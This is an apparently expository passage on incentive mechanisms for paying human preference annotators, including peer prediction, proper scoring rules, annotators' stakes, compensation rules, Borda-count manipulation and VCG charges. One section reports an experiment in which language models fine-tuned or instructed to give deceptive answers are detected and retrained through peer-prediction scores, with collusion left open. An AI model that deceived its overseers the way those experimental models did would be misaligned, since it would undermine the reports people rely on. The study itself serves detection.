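| Ben prefers | Cara prefers | Chance | Anna says "polite" | Anna says "blunt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joking | polite | 28% | $2 | −$2 |
| joking | joking | 28% | $0 | $0 |
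| blunt | polite | 28% | $0 | $0 |
| blunt | joking | 16% | −$2 | $2 |

On average, she expects to gain 24 cents by telling the truth, lose 24 cents by lying, and get nothing by clicking at random. In the last row, Anna's honest answer completes a cycle in which polite beats blunt, blunt beats joking, and joking beats polite. In the top row, lying would complete a cycle. She gains $2 when her report prevents a cycle, loses $2 when it creates one, and gets nothing when neither answer would create one.

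The theorem requires *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a beats b more than half the time, and b beats c more than half the time, then a must beat c more often than a beats b or b beats c. The Bradley-Terry model has this property because the reward gap between a and c is the sum of the two smaller gaps. The 80% model in the table just misses it, since all its chances are equal, but Chen and colleagues show that the payment works there too. Weaker transitivity isn't enough, as another of their examples shows. In it, annotators pick the better of two items adjacent in quality 90% of the time, but pick the best item over the worst only 60% of the time. An honest Anna would lose about 21 cents on average, so she would do better to lie.

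If strong transitivity holds, there are at least three items and three annotators, and there are enough comparisons for everyone to have a Ben and a Cara, then honesty is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who lies while the others are honest expects to earn less. Honesty also pays more than any other equilibrium in which everybody follows the same strategy, except the one where everybody reports the opposite of what they think, which pays the same. Giving everyone a Ben and a Cara may require the developer to collect up to six times as many distinct comparisons as it otherwise would. Essentially no other payment formula based on three reports makes honesty strictly best whenever Ben is more likely than Cara to agree with Anna, whichever answer she favours. Any formula that does can differ from this one only in its scale and by an amount that doesn't depend on Anna's own report.

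But the scheme is expensive if annotators can't owe the developer money. Suppose Anna's two minutes of reading are again worth 50 cents. The developer has to raise the scale to about $2.08 a point to make reading worthwhile, and then add about $4.17 to every payment so that the lowest is zero. On average, an honest annotator then gets $4.67 per comparison, and a random clicker still gets $4.17. If the developer knew the answer, the fixed prize of $1.67 for a correct choice would cost only $1.34 on average at the same 80% accuracy.

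Chen and colleagues tested their payment on rankings of ten kinds of sushi that 5,000 Japanese respondents had given in an earlier survey. For each person, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other respondents at random, computed the payment from the three people's rankings, and averaged the result over 100 draws. The average payment was 0.138 points, and 78.5% of respondents had a positive average. With random answers in place of the real ones, only about half did. The payment assumes strong transitivity, which 69% of the sushi triples satisfied in the main test's sample of 249 women, so it can work even when some triples violate the assumption.

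Nobody had promised the respondents these payments, so the test shows only what honest answers would have earned and leaves open whether people would have given them. Reversing all of one's answers reverses the sign of the payment, so roughly a fifth of the respondents would have earned at least as much by reporting the opposite of their tastes. Chance in the draws explains some of these cases, but other respondents may have had unusual tastes.

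The theorem does not cover such people, because it assumes that annotators are alike and that neither item is the favourite before anyone reads them. Suppose instead that Anna prefers the blunt reply but knows from experience that most people like politeness. She expects Ben to prefer the joke to the blunt reply and Cara to prefer the polite reply to the joke, so she expects to earn more by answering "polite", just as under output agreement. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which an early adopter of new phones has two late adopters as peers. They consider their assumption reasonable for the quality of language models' answers, where people broadly agree, and doubtful for political opinions. The payment therefore suits questions about a shared quality that everyone perceives with some error. It suits questions about personal taste only where tastes are much alike. How alike they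 are in real data is discussed later.

### When annotators care about more than their average pay

Under all these payment schemes, honest answers earn the most on average. But as with scoring rules, an annotator who must pass a threshold to earn a bonus or keep her job may do better by answering dishonestly.

The *peer truth serum*, another repair of output agreement, shows how this can go wrong. It pays for a match in inverse proportion to how common the answer is. In the email example, a match on "polite" pays $1.33 and a match on "blunt" pays $4. Honesty earns both kinds of annotator the most on average. But an annotator who gets her bonus only if she earns $4 should always say "blunt". She then gets the bonus whenever her peer prefers the blunt reply, which happens 25% of the time. If she is honest, she gets it only when they both prefer that reply, which happens 8.5% of the time.

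Caution can also distort reports. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with only two items, each used once for the bonus and once for the penalty, an honest annotator has about a 5% chance of the lowest possible score. If she always says "polite", her score is zero every time, so she avoids that risk but gives up an average of 4.5 cents per item.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stronger standard. Honesty must *stochastically dominate* every alternative, which means that for every amount t,

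chance of scoring at least t when honest ≥ chance of scoring at least t when lying

given that the others are honest. A standard result in economics says that this holds exactly when honesty is best for everyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, however they feel about risk and wherever the thresholds lie. None of the earlier schemes they examined meets the standard without strong assumptions about how annotators' views are related.

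One simple fix is to let the score set the annotator's chance of winning a prize, as in Hossain and Okui's rule. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser had already suggested this for cautious annotators. But a single draw loses most of the information in the score. Zhang and colleagues measure this loss by *sensitivity*, which is the rate at which the expected score rises with an annotator's effort, divided by the random variation in the score. For output agreement over 100 items, holding one lottery for the whole batch cuts sensitivity by a factor of ten. Splitting the batch into groups and holding a lottery for each recovers part of the lost sensitivity.

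Their own scheme, *enforced agreement*, needs no lottery. The developer fixes in advance how many times each answer will count, say 50 "polite" and 50 "blunt" out of 100. If an annotator says "polite" 75 times, the developer flips 25 of those answers at random before counting her matches with a peer. Because the total is fixed, she can't gain by saying "polite" more often. Lying can only put her answers on the wrong items. In the email example, answering honestly on one item of each kind gives 1.12 expected matches (0.78 + 0.34), while swapping the two answers gives 0.88 (0.22 + 0.66).

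For questions with two possible answers, Zhang and colleagues prove that honesty stochastically dominates under this scheme, meaning that no other strategy gives an annotator a better chance of reaching any given score. The proof assumes that a peer is more likely to give an answer when it is also the annotator's own honest answer. The guarantee fails with more than two answers. They also simulated 50 annotators and 500 tasks, using agreement rates from real labels of chemical compounds. For a given level of effort, a threshold bonus based on enforced agreement cost less than any other combination they tried.

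### Paying for agreement between whole rankings

Developers often collect rankings of several answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and a ranking contains many comparisons at once. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, pay for agreement between rankings directly. For each peer who ranked the same M answers, an annotator scores

pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order = M(M − 1)/2 − 2d

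where d, the *Kendall tau distance*, is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently. With four answers there are six pairs, so if she and her peer disagree on one pair, she scores 4. The developer adds up her scores over all the peers.

This is output agreement again, applied to each pair and without a penalty term. It relies on two assumptions about what annotators know. First, before anyone reads the answers, each answer must be equally likely to hold any rank. Second, an annotator's impressions must be *stochastically order consistent*, meaning that any set of impressions that puts two answers in the right order is more likely than the same set with those two swapped, whatever the impressions of the other answers. Then, for every pair, an annotator's own impression is her best guess at a peer's, so she never has reason to think she is in the minority.

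Several standard models satisfy the condition. In Thurstone's, each annotator sees each answer's true quality plus a bell-shaped error. In Mallows's, a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. Annotators may differ in accuracy, which the bonus-penalty theorem doesn't allow. Some models fail the condition, such as one whose errors follow the Cauchy distribution, in which very large errors are common. Chen and colleagues also show that wherever the condition fails, there is a case in which no fixed payment rule of this general kind, based only on the annotator's and her peers' reports, makes honesty an equilibrium.

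Under the condition, and with no ties in quality, they prove that honesty stochastically dominates every other report when the peers are honest. The proof turns a false ranking into the true one by repeatedly swapping two neighbours in the wrong order, as bubble sort does. Each swap changes only one comparison, and each peer is more likely than not to agree with the corrected order. Each swap therefore shifts the whole distribution of scores up or leaves it unchanged, and reaching the true ranking takes at most M(M − 1)/2 swaps.

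The theorem extends to reports that only name the top few answers or sort them into tiers. It also covers annotators who each rank a different subset, as long as somebody else might have ranked every pair they report. In that case, the developer has to score each annotator against one randomly chosen peer. If the developer instead added up scores from an accurate peer on one pair and a careless peer on another, an honest ranking could be more likely than a false one to get the lowest total.

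Chen and colleagues simulated 25 annotators ranking 30 items, 600 times under each of the two models. In one version everyone was honest, in another everyone ranked at random, and in a third a single annotator ranked at random among honest peers. In both models, the honest scores were higher across the whole distribution. The theorem predicts this, so the result mainly confirms the proof. In further simulations of subtler lies, a ranking with 15 random swaps of neighbouring items came closest to the honest scores, and a fully reversed ranking did worst.

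The sushi data are a harder test, because nothing guarantees that they satisfy the condition. Each trial used 25 real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. These earned high scores more often than random rankings, but they didn't dominate at every threshold. When the researchers scrambled one person's ranking with 1 to 45 random swaps of adjacent items, her average score fell as the number of swaps rose. As in the earlier sushi test, they paid nobody and assumed the rankings were honest.

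### Peer prediction among language models

Some developers also use language models as annotators or judges, and the same payments can serve as a training reward. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a separate model, the expert, to predict a third model's answer. The score is

ln(expert's probability for the third model's answer after reading the first) − ln(its probability before)

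This resembles Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's method, except that the expert, rather than the developer, works out what each answer implies about the others. The expert earns a logarithmic score for its own forecasts. In the email example, a participant that privately favours the blunt reply expects about 0.020 for saying so and −0.018 for saying "polite".

If all the models share the same prior beliefs about how their answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic because models train on different data. They therefore prove a second theorem, which assumes that each model's beliefs are drawn independently from a common population. If the pool of models is large enough, then with high probability no model can gain more than a small amount ε by lying while the rest are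 honest. Roughly speaking, a lie that would exploit one model's unusual beliefs gains little when the pool is large and representative.

The theorem's guarantee may require a very large pool. The theorem limits how far one answer can shift the log-probability of another, and how far two models' log-probabilities for an answer can differ. If both limits are 1 and there are two possible answers, the formula gives about 1,300 participants and 1,300 experts for a 95% chance that no model can gain more than 0.1 by lying. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its success isn't evidence for the guarantee.

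The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy on questions from 85 fields. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, without an answer key. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert was an untuned model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the participants' size. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge recovered less.

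In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores separated honest from deceptive answers. A model acting as an ordinary judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction worked even when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it improved as the size gap grew.

The questions had correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy. Honest models tend to agree on such questions because they have learned about the same world. Annotators reporting their own tastes have no such common reference. The deceptive models were also instructed to deceive, rather than to find the lie that would score best. The theorems cover a model that lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion largely to further research.

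### Agreement on an uninformative answer

The main objection to peer prediction is that annotators may all agree on something that has nothing to do with the question. Under output agreement, for example, they can all click the left-hand answer every time and get full pay without reading anything.

One reply is to make such a pattern unprofitable. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and the bonus-penalty payment, annotators who ignore what they read earn zero on average, so honest ones do better. But the uninformative pattern is still an equilibrium. If Ben and Cara click without reading, Anna earns nothing on average whatever she reports, so she has no reason to read. Annotators would have to switch to honest reporting together. The bonus-penalty theorem also compares honesty only with patterns in which everyone uses the same strategy. Chen and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, concede that patterns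 with different strategies might pay more, but think them unlikely because they would take complex coordination.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model annotators' effort as well as their honesty, and list three properties that a good mechanism should have. The first, "Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility", would, judging by its name, rule out uninformative equilibria instead of only making them pay badly. The other two are a version of equilibrium truthfulness and "Effort Competitiveness". They propose a family of mechanisms, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three.

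A more practical reply is to remove anything annotators could coordinate on. "Always pick the left-hand answer" produces agreement only if everyone sees the same answer on the left, so Chen and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers separately for each annotator. If annotators can then react only to the quality they perceive, and any ranking could occur whatever the true order, the Kendall tau payment is highest when everyone ranks honestly, and the only other strategy that pays as much is for everyone to reverse their honest ranking. No peer-prediction payment can break that tie without outside knowledge of what annotators are likely to think, but a few items with obvious answers would reveal whether everyone was reversing their rankings.

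Shuffling doesn't hide features that annotators can spot without judging quality. Chen and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who ranks papers by their authors' institutions. Annotators could use the length of an answer in the same way, without needing to talk to each other. Suppose Anna, Ben and Cara all report that the longer reply is better. Length orders the three replies without error, so their reports never form a cycle. If every order of length is equally likely, each of them expects 67 cents under the bonus-penalty payment, against 24 cents for honest reading at 80% accuracy, and also saves the two minutes of reading. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that annotators see nothing but their own impression of quality, but real annotators see much more.

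In 2016, Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown argued that this problem is unavoidable whenever people can coordinate on something easy to observe. They compared peer prediction with a simpler scheme, in which trusted evaluators check a random sample of reports and every unchecked report earns a flat fee. The simpler scheme gave stronger guarantees with fewer checks than a large class of peer-prediction methods. This is a good reason to spend money on checking instead when a trusted evaluator can answer the question, but no evaluator can check an annotator's own taste.

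## Why a stake in the model defeats payments for accuracy

The payments so far work for an annotator who wants only money. Now suppose that she also cares how the chatbot turns out. As before, the developer asks her for the probability that the next user will choose the polite reply and pays her by the quadratic rule. It also trains the chatbot to be more polite the higher the number she reports, and she would like a more polite chatbot. Let b be the value to her of the change in the model when her report r rises from 0 to 1, and assume that smaller changes are worth proportionally less. Her expected total is then

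a × (1 − p(1 − p)) − a × (r − p)² + b × r

where a is the payment scale and p is what she believes. The first term doesn't depend on her report. Setting the slope of the other two to zero gives −2a(r − p) + b = 0, so

best report = p + b/(2a)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. For someone who wants a blunter chatbot, b is negative and the lowest possible report is 0.

If the annotator's belief is 0.6 and the scale is 10 cents, she reports 0.7 when b is 2 cents, and the developer can't distinguish her from an honest annotator who believes 0.7. When b is 10 cents, the formula gives 1.1, so she reports the maximum, 1.

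Any stake, however small, can distort her report, because the cost of a lie grows with the square of its size, while the benefit grows in proportion to its size. With the 2-cent stake, shading the report by one point costs her a thousandth of a cent and gains her a fiftieth of a cent. Other smooth proper rules have the same weakness. Under the logarithmic rule with the same a and b, she would report about 0.65. She would never report 1, because she would then risk an infinite penalty. But her net gain from reporting 0.7 under the quadratic rule is only a tenth of a cent, and many people wouldn't bother to work out how to earn it.

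The developer can reduce the distortion by paying more. To keep it to at most e, the developer has to set the scale a to at least b/(2e). With a 10-cent stake, this means a scale of at least $1 per item to keep the distortion to at most 0.05, and $5 to keep it to at most 0.01. Honest annotators earn at least three quarters of the scale on average, and the developer has to pay everyone at this rate because it doesn't know who has a stake.

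In most annotation work, the annotator chooses an answer instead of giving a probability. If the developer pays an amount a for matching a known answer, and the annotator thinks answer A is right with probability p, she expects a × p for naming A and a × (1 − p) for naming B. When p is above one half, naming B costs her a(2p − 1), so she lies if changing the label is worth more to her than that. At 10 cents a match, a lie costs her 2 cents when she is 60% sure, 6 cents when she is 80% sure and 9 cents when she is 95% sure.

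A small stake in the model doesn't change what an annotator reports on items where she is confident, but on close calls a lie barely lowers her expected pay and looks most like an honest mistake.

### Influence is weight times value

The stake per unit of report has two factors:

b = value to her of moving the model × weight of her report in training

The annotator from the first section would pay $100 to have the chatbot always give the polite reply instead of the other. Suppose the developer averages n reports on the question and trains the chatbot to give the polite reply with a probability equal to the average, so each report has weight 1/n. The table shows the results for this annotator if their belief is 0.6.

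| Reports | b | Best report at a 10-cent scale | Scale that keeps distortion to 0.05 | Scale × reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.00 | 1 | $10.00 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | $0.10 | 1 | $1.00 | $1,000 |
| 10,000 | $0.01 | 0.65 | $0.10 | $1,000 |

If the pay per report is fixed, collecting more reports makes each annotator more honest. But if the developer spreads a fixed budget over more reports, the distortion stays the same, because the pay for each report falls as fast as its influence.

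The weight applies to each report separately. An annotator who submits fifty of the thousand reports has the same reason to shade each one, and the fifty together move the model fifty times as far as one would. This matters because developers sometimes hire only a few dozen people, so one person may submit a large share of the reports.

An annotator with a political or moral cause may also count a change's effect on everybody, which can be worth far more to her than anything she gains from using the chatbot herself. If she thinks a change would benefit each of 100 million users by a tenth of a cent, she values it at $100,000. With a thousand reports, her b is $100, which is more than any plausible payment per label.

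Annotators who coordinate their reports can undo the protection that comes from having many annotators. Suppose a hundred of the thousand annotators would each pay $100 for politeness. Acting alone, each counts only her own gain, so b is 10 cents. If they agree to act for the group, each report is worth 10 cents to each of the hundred members, so b is $10, and the developer needs a scale of $100 to keep the distortion to 0.05. Hiring more annotators doesn't help if the group remains a tenth of the total. With a thousand members among ten thousand annotators, b is still $10, because each report has a tenth of the influence but benefits ten times as many members.

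Such a group may be hard to hold together, since each member would do better if the others lied and she didn't. But an outsider could pay the members to lie. At a 10-cent scale, moving a report from 0.6 to 1 costs an annotator 1.6 cents in expected pay. For $1.60, plus something for their trouble, the outsider could compensate a hundred annotators and raise the average of a thousand reports by 0.04.

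### The same problem with payments for agreement

An annotator whose payment depends on other annotators' reports earns more by being honest than by lying, but a large enough stake in the model outweighs the difference. For example, an annotator's honest answer might be "polite", but they would gain 10 cents by getting "blunt" into the training data. The figures below use the examples from the last two sections and assume that everyone else is honest.

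| Payment | Cost of the lie per $1 of scale | Scale at which the lie costs 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prize for matching a known answer, 80% sure | 60 cents | $0.17 |
| Output agreement | 56 cents | $0.18 |
| Bonus-penalty payment, 80% accuracy | 48 cents | $0.21 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 6 cents | $1.67 |
| Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, quadratic | 1.4 cents | $6.94 |

Output agreement works well here because "polite" is the popular answer, though it gives people with minority views a reason to lie. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule deducts what anyone could earn by always giving the popular answer. This stops annotators from profiting by guessing, but it also removes most of the money that would have given this annotator a reason to tell the truth.

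Scoring annotators against their peers creates a problem that scoring against known answers doesn't. Honesty is the best strategy when peers are honest, but peers with a stake may not be. If 36% of the annotators always say "blunt" in order to steer the model, someone with no stake who prefers the polite reply should expect a random peer to say "blunt" more often than "polite". Under output agreement she then earns more by lying too, because the steering group's answers affect other annotators' payments as well as the training data.

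Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, gives a condition under which honest advice survives such pressures. It covers advisers whose pay depends on a label, which may be a verified outcome or a peer's report. Honesty is still best if

honest margin > outside interest + 2 × sensitivity × leakage

An annotator's outside interest is the most she could gain from a change in the decision. Leakage is the most her report can shift the probabilities of the label used to pay her. Sensitivity is how much her pay depends on that label.

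Suppose the prize for matching the label is $1 and an annotator is 60% sure of her answer, so she expects to earn 20 cents more by reporting honestly than by lying. If her report can shift the label's probabilities by 5 points, leakage may use up 10 cents of that margin, which leaves 10 cents to outweigh her stake. A $10 prize would leave $1. But if she can shift the probabilities by 10 points, nothing is left however large the prize, because the margin and the loss from leakage both grow in proportion to it. In Della Penna's terms, the buyer can outbid an interest in the decision but not control over the evaluator.

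If a developer paid annotators for agreeing with a reward model trained on their own labels, each annotator's reports would affect the standard used to score her. Scoring her against a label built only from other people's reports avoids this leakage, although her report can still influence the model.

### Deducting the stake from the payment

Boutilier asks whether a buyer who knows an adviser's stake can cancel its effect. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the chance of rain is low and rent a banquet hall if it is high. The weather forecaster she asks is related to the hall's owner.

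In the email example, suppose the developer releases the polite version of the chatbot if the annotator's forecast is at least 0.5, and the blunt version otherwise. Her honest forecast is 0.6, the scale is $10, and the release of the blunt version is worth $2 to her. If she reports 0.6, she expects $7.60. If she reports just under 0.5, her expected payment from the developer falls by about 10 cents, to $7.50, but she also gets the release she values at $2, for a total of about $9.50.

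Boutilier starts from the annotator's *net score*, which is the payment plus her stake in the decision that her report leads to. The annotator maximises this total, so the total has to be proper, rather than the payment alone. The developer can therefore pay her any proper score minus her stake in the decision it takes. Here, it pays the quadratic score and deducts $2 whenever it releases the blunt version. An honest report then gives her $7.60 in total, and the lie gives her $7.50.

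He calls such a payment a *compensation rule*, and his theorem says that no other kind of payment works. A rule makes honesty best for this adviser exactly when

payment = proper score built from a convex curve G − her stake in the decision taken

The payment makes honesty the annotator's strictly best choice exactly when G is strictly convex. If G is strictly convex, honesty is strictly best because the deduction cancels her stake and leaves a proper score. Conversely, any payment that makes her honest must, when added to her stake, give her a proper score, and every proper score comes from a convex curve. An ordinary scoring rule deducts nothing, so in general it fails once she has a stake.

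The developer doesn't have to announce how it will decide. It can publish the score and promise to deduct the annotator's stake in whatever it later does. Keeping the decision rule secret without making the deduction would weaken her reason to lie but not remove it, since she could still guess the threshold.

The deduction can leave her owing money. Suppose the scale is only $1 and she believes 0.3. If she reports 0.3, the developer releases the blunt version. She then expects a score of 79 cents minus a $2 deduction, a loss of $1.21, so she would rather not take part. Boutilier's *weak participation* condition rules this out by requiring that an honest adviser never expects a negative payment. At every belief, G must be at least as high as her stake in the decision her honest report leads to.

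Even then, she may prefer to stay silent. If she believes 0.6, she expects 76 cents for saying so, and the developer releases the polite version. But if she thinks the developer would release the blunt version without her advice, staying silent is worth $2 to her. *Strong participation* requires G to be at least as high as her stake in her favourite decision, at every belief. Adding $1.25 to every payment achieves this, because it raises the minimum of G from 75 cents to $2. At a belief of 0.6, she then expects to be paid $2.01 for a forecast that a neutral annotator would have given for 76 cents.

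The cheapest rule that meets the strong condition would pay her $2 if the developer releases the polite version and nothing if it releases the blunt one. She ends up with $2 either way, so she has no reason to lie or to tell the truth. Boutilier advises choosing experts whose interests are small or match the buyer's, or who have to give a forecast as part of their job.

### When the buyer doesn't know the stake

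If the developer knows each of the annotator's stakes only to within a range d dollars wide, a compensation rule can limit her gain from lying but can't eliminate it. Boutilier shows that she can gain at most 2d if the developer deducts any fixed estimates within those ranges. Suppose an honest report leads to the polite version, in which her stake is between $0 and $0.50, and a lie leads to the blunt version, in which her stake is between $1.75 and $2.25, so d is 50 cents. If her true stakes are $0 and $2.25 but the developer deducts $0.50 and $1.75, it deducts 50 cents too much when she is honest and 50 cents too little when she lies, so she can gain up to $1 by lying.

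A *uniform* rule always uses the same point in each range, such as the middle, which halves the bound to d. In the example, the developer would deduct $0.25 and $2. These differ by $1.75, while the true difference is $2.25, so she could gain at most 50 cents.

This also limits how far she will lie. At a $10 scale, a gain of 50 cents covers the expected loss from a misreport of at most 0.22, so she will change the decision only if her belief lies between 0.5 and 0.72. A wrong decision close to the threshold does the developer little harm, because it is nearly indifferent between the two versions. Boutilier suggests making the score curve bend most sharply near the thresholds where a wrong decision would harm the buyer most, since lies elsewhere don't change the decision.

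When training responds smoothly to reports, as in the formula at the start of this section, the developer can deduct an estimate of b for each unit of report. The distortion then shrinks to the error in that estimate divided by 2a, so an estimate that is 2 cents off distorts reports as much as an uncorrected 2-cent stake.

A buyer of labels will rarely have a good estimate of how much an annotator stands to gain by misreporting. It would have to know what every annotator hopes the model will do on each topic, including hopes that come from a political cause or an outside employer. It would also have to know how much one label changes the finished model, which it could measure directly only by retraining the model without that label. Even then, it would need to know the annotator's own guess about her influence, because that guess determines what she does.

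Asking the annotator to state her stake doesn't solve the problem. If the developer deducts the stake she states, she can say she has none and collect both the full score and the benefit of steering the model. If the developer instead compensates her for decisions she dislikes, she can exaggerate how much she dislikes them. Boutilier reports preliminary results with Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that a buyer of forecasts who always takes the best decision can't, in general, elicit both the stake and the forecast truthfully.

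Deducting what an annotator gains from the model from her payment is also circular when the question is about her own preferences. The developer would need to know how much she gains from each kind of model, which is what it wants her to report. VCG payments (named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves) avoid this by computing her charge from the other annotators' reports.

### When reports decide what the developer observes

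The mayor can see afterwards whether it rained, whichever venue she chooses. But chatbot users react only to the replies they see, so if annotators' reports determine which reply is sent, they also determine which reaction the developer can score. This can give annotators a reason to lie even if they have no stake in the model, as with the annotator who falsely reported a 5% chance for the polite reply so that the developer would send the blunt one, to which users' reaction was easy to predict.

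Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm found a payment that removes that incentive when the developer always sends the reply with the higher forecast. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, derive it as a special case of a general theorem. If the annotator gave the chosen reply a probability r of satisfying the user, she scores

2r − r² if it does, and −r² if it doesn't

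If her forecast p is honest, this payment averages p². On a $10 scale, she expects $3.60 if the developer sends the polite reply, which has a 60% chance of succeeding, and 10 cents if it sends the blunt one, which has a 10% chance. She therefore wants the developer to send the better reply. Adding a flat fee can keep her from owing money when the reply fails.

The payment gives her no reason to be accurate about the reply that the developer doesn't send. She can report any chance below 60% for the blunt reply and earn the same. If she has an outside interest in getting the blunt reply sent, the payment deters her only by the $3.50 she would lose.

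Oesterheld and Conitzer explain in *Decision Scoring Rules* how little payments for accuracy can elicit from an expert whose recommended action the buyer always follows. A payment can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best, how much value the buyer should expect from it, and the expert's forecast of any evidence the buyer observes privately. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would tempt the expert to recommend whichever action's results are easiest to predict. In one of their examples, the best action leads to one of m equally likely outcomes, while a bad action always leads to the same outcome. Under a quadratic scoring rule, the expert's expected score is 1/m for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

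The payments that have been shown to work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the buyer's project. For example, an annotator might earn more when users are more satisfied. Shares also give her a reason not to act on a competing interest, but only if her share of the developer's loss from a bad decision exceeds what she would gain from it. A low-paid annotator with one vote among thousands is unlikely to have a large enough share.

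The problem is worse when several experts revise a forecast in turn and are paid for improving it. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two fifths. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which she thinks is the worse choice, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

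Randomising the decision removes this incentive. The developer gives every action some chance of being chosen and divides the annotator's score by the probability of the action it takes. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows why this works. An action with probability φ contributes φ × (1/φ) × score to her expected pay, so φ cancels. Her expected pay is the same as if the developer took every action and scored every forecast, so she earns nothing by influencing which action it takes.

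If the developer sends the more promising reply 95% of the time, a forecast about the other reply is scored only 5% of the time and pays twenty times as much when it is. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that payments can make honesty strictly the best strategy for forecasts about every action only if the buyer has some chance of taking each one, because the buyer can't reward accuracy in a forecast that is never tested.

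However, randomising barely reduces the incentive to lie for an annotator with a stake in the decision. If she would gain $2 from the blunt reply and can raise its chance of being chosen from 5% to 95%, lying is still worth $1.80 to her.

A report can also change how users behave, as when the chatbot displayed the polite reply more prominently the higher the forecast. The best-paid report is then generally inaccurate. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecaster would still have a reason to report a self-consistent number if she ignored her influence on the resulting chance.

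This kind of influence also makes a stake distort reports more. Suppose an annotator believes the chance is 50% and will stay there if she reports 50%, b is 2 cents, and the scale a is $1. If she has no influence over users, she reports 51%. If each point she adds raises the real chance by c points, with c below one half, she raises her report by b/(2a) divided by (1 − 2c). With c at 0.4, as in the earlier example, she reports 55%, because her exaggeration partly comes true and so she loses less of the payment for accuracy.

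### How ordinary training rewards misreporting

In most preference annotation, the developer pays a flat rate and fits one reward model to everybody's choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what happens when those choices depend on *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is usually hidden context, because developers pool the data without names.

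They prove that the reward model then ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data and that the developer picks pairs to compare uniformly at random. This happens because, setting aside a small correction that keeps the scores finite, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model makes each answer's predicted wins, summed over all opponents, equal its actual wins. An answer with more predicted wins must have a higher score, so the scores rank answers by total wins.

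An and Du point out that preference learning follows this voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences. Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can reward voters for misreporting. Siththaranjan and colleagues note this but don't give an example.

The three replies to the professor provide an example. Sixty annotators like the polite reply best and the blunt one second, while the other forty reverse that order. All of them like the joke least. Suppose the forty pretend to prefer the joke to the polite reply.

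| | Everyone honest | Forty annotators misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Polite beats blunt | 60% | 60% |
| Polite beats joking | 100% | 60% |
| Blunt beats joking | 100% | 100% |
| Borda count, polite | 80% | 60% |
| Borda count, blunt | 70% | 70% |
| Borda count, joking | 0% | 20% |

The blunt reply now ranks first, although a majority still says the polite one is better. Twenty-one of the forty annotators would have been enough to cause this. Each only has to click on the joke whenever it appears beside the polite reply. They do not have to lie about the comparison they care about, between polite and blunt, so checking those answers would not reveal the manipulation.

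When there are only two replies, an annotator has no reason to name the one she likes less. Adding a third reply can give her a reason, because the reward model scores each reply using all of its comparisons. A polite reply's score, for example, also depends on how it compares with jokes that nobody wants. Paying for accuracy doesn't solve this, because annotators are reporting their tastes. Changing the training rule has a drawback too. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that strategyproof rules must sacrifice social welfare in the worst case.

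Borda count doesn't guarantee a good result from honest reports either, because it ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose mentioning it takes one unit of benefit from each of 80 richer students and gives 20 units to each of 20 poorer students. The average student gains 3.2 units, but mentioning the grant loses by 80 votes to 20.

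They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited honest data, because a choice doesn't show how much the annotator cares. The poorer students have the most to gain from exaggerating. If a lie tipped the result their way, it would raise the average benefit, so a rule that only stopped them from lying would leave them with the worse chatbot.

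## Charging annotators for their influence

One way to deal with exaggeration is to charge annotators for their influence. An annotator may have a stake in the model and push it her way as hard as she likes, provided she pays for the loss this causes everyone else. Unlike a compensation rule, this charge doesn't require the developer to know her stake.

### The VCG payment

Suppose three annotators are deciding whether a chatbot gives reply A or reply B. The first would pay $6 to have A instead of B, the second would pay $4 to have B, and the third would pay $1 to have B. The developer asks each annotator how much they would pay and picks the reply with the larger total, so A wins by $6 to $5.

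Economists developed the VCG payment between 1961 and 1973. Under it, each annotator pays

charge = the most the others could have had without her − what the others get with her

Without the first annotator, the other two would have got B, which together they value at $5 more than A. She therefore pays $5 and is still $1 better off than she would be with B. The other two pay nothing, because A would have won without either of them.

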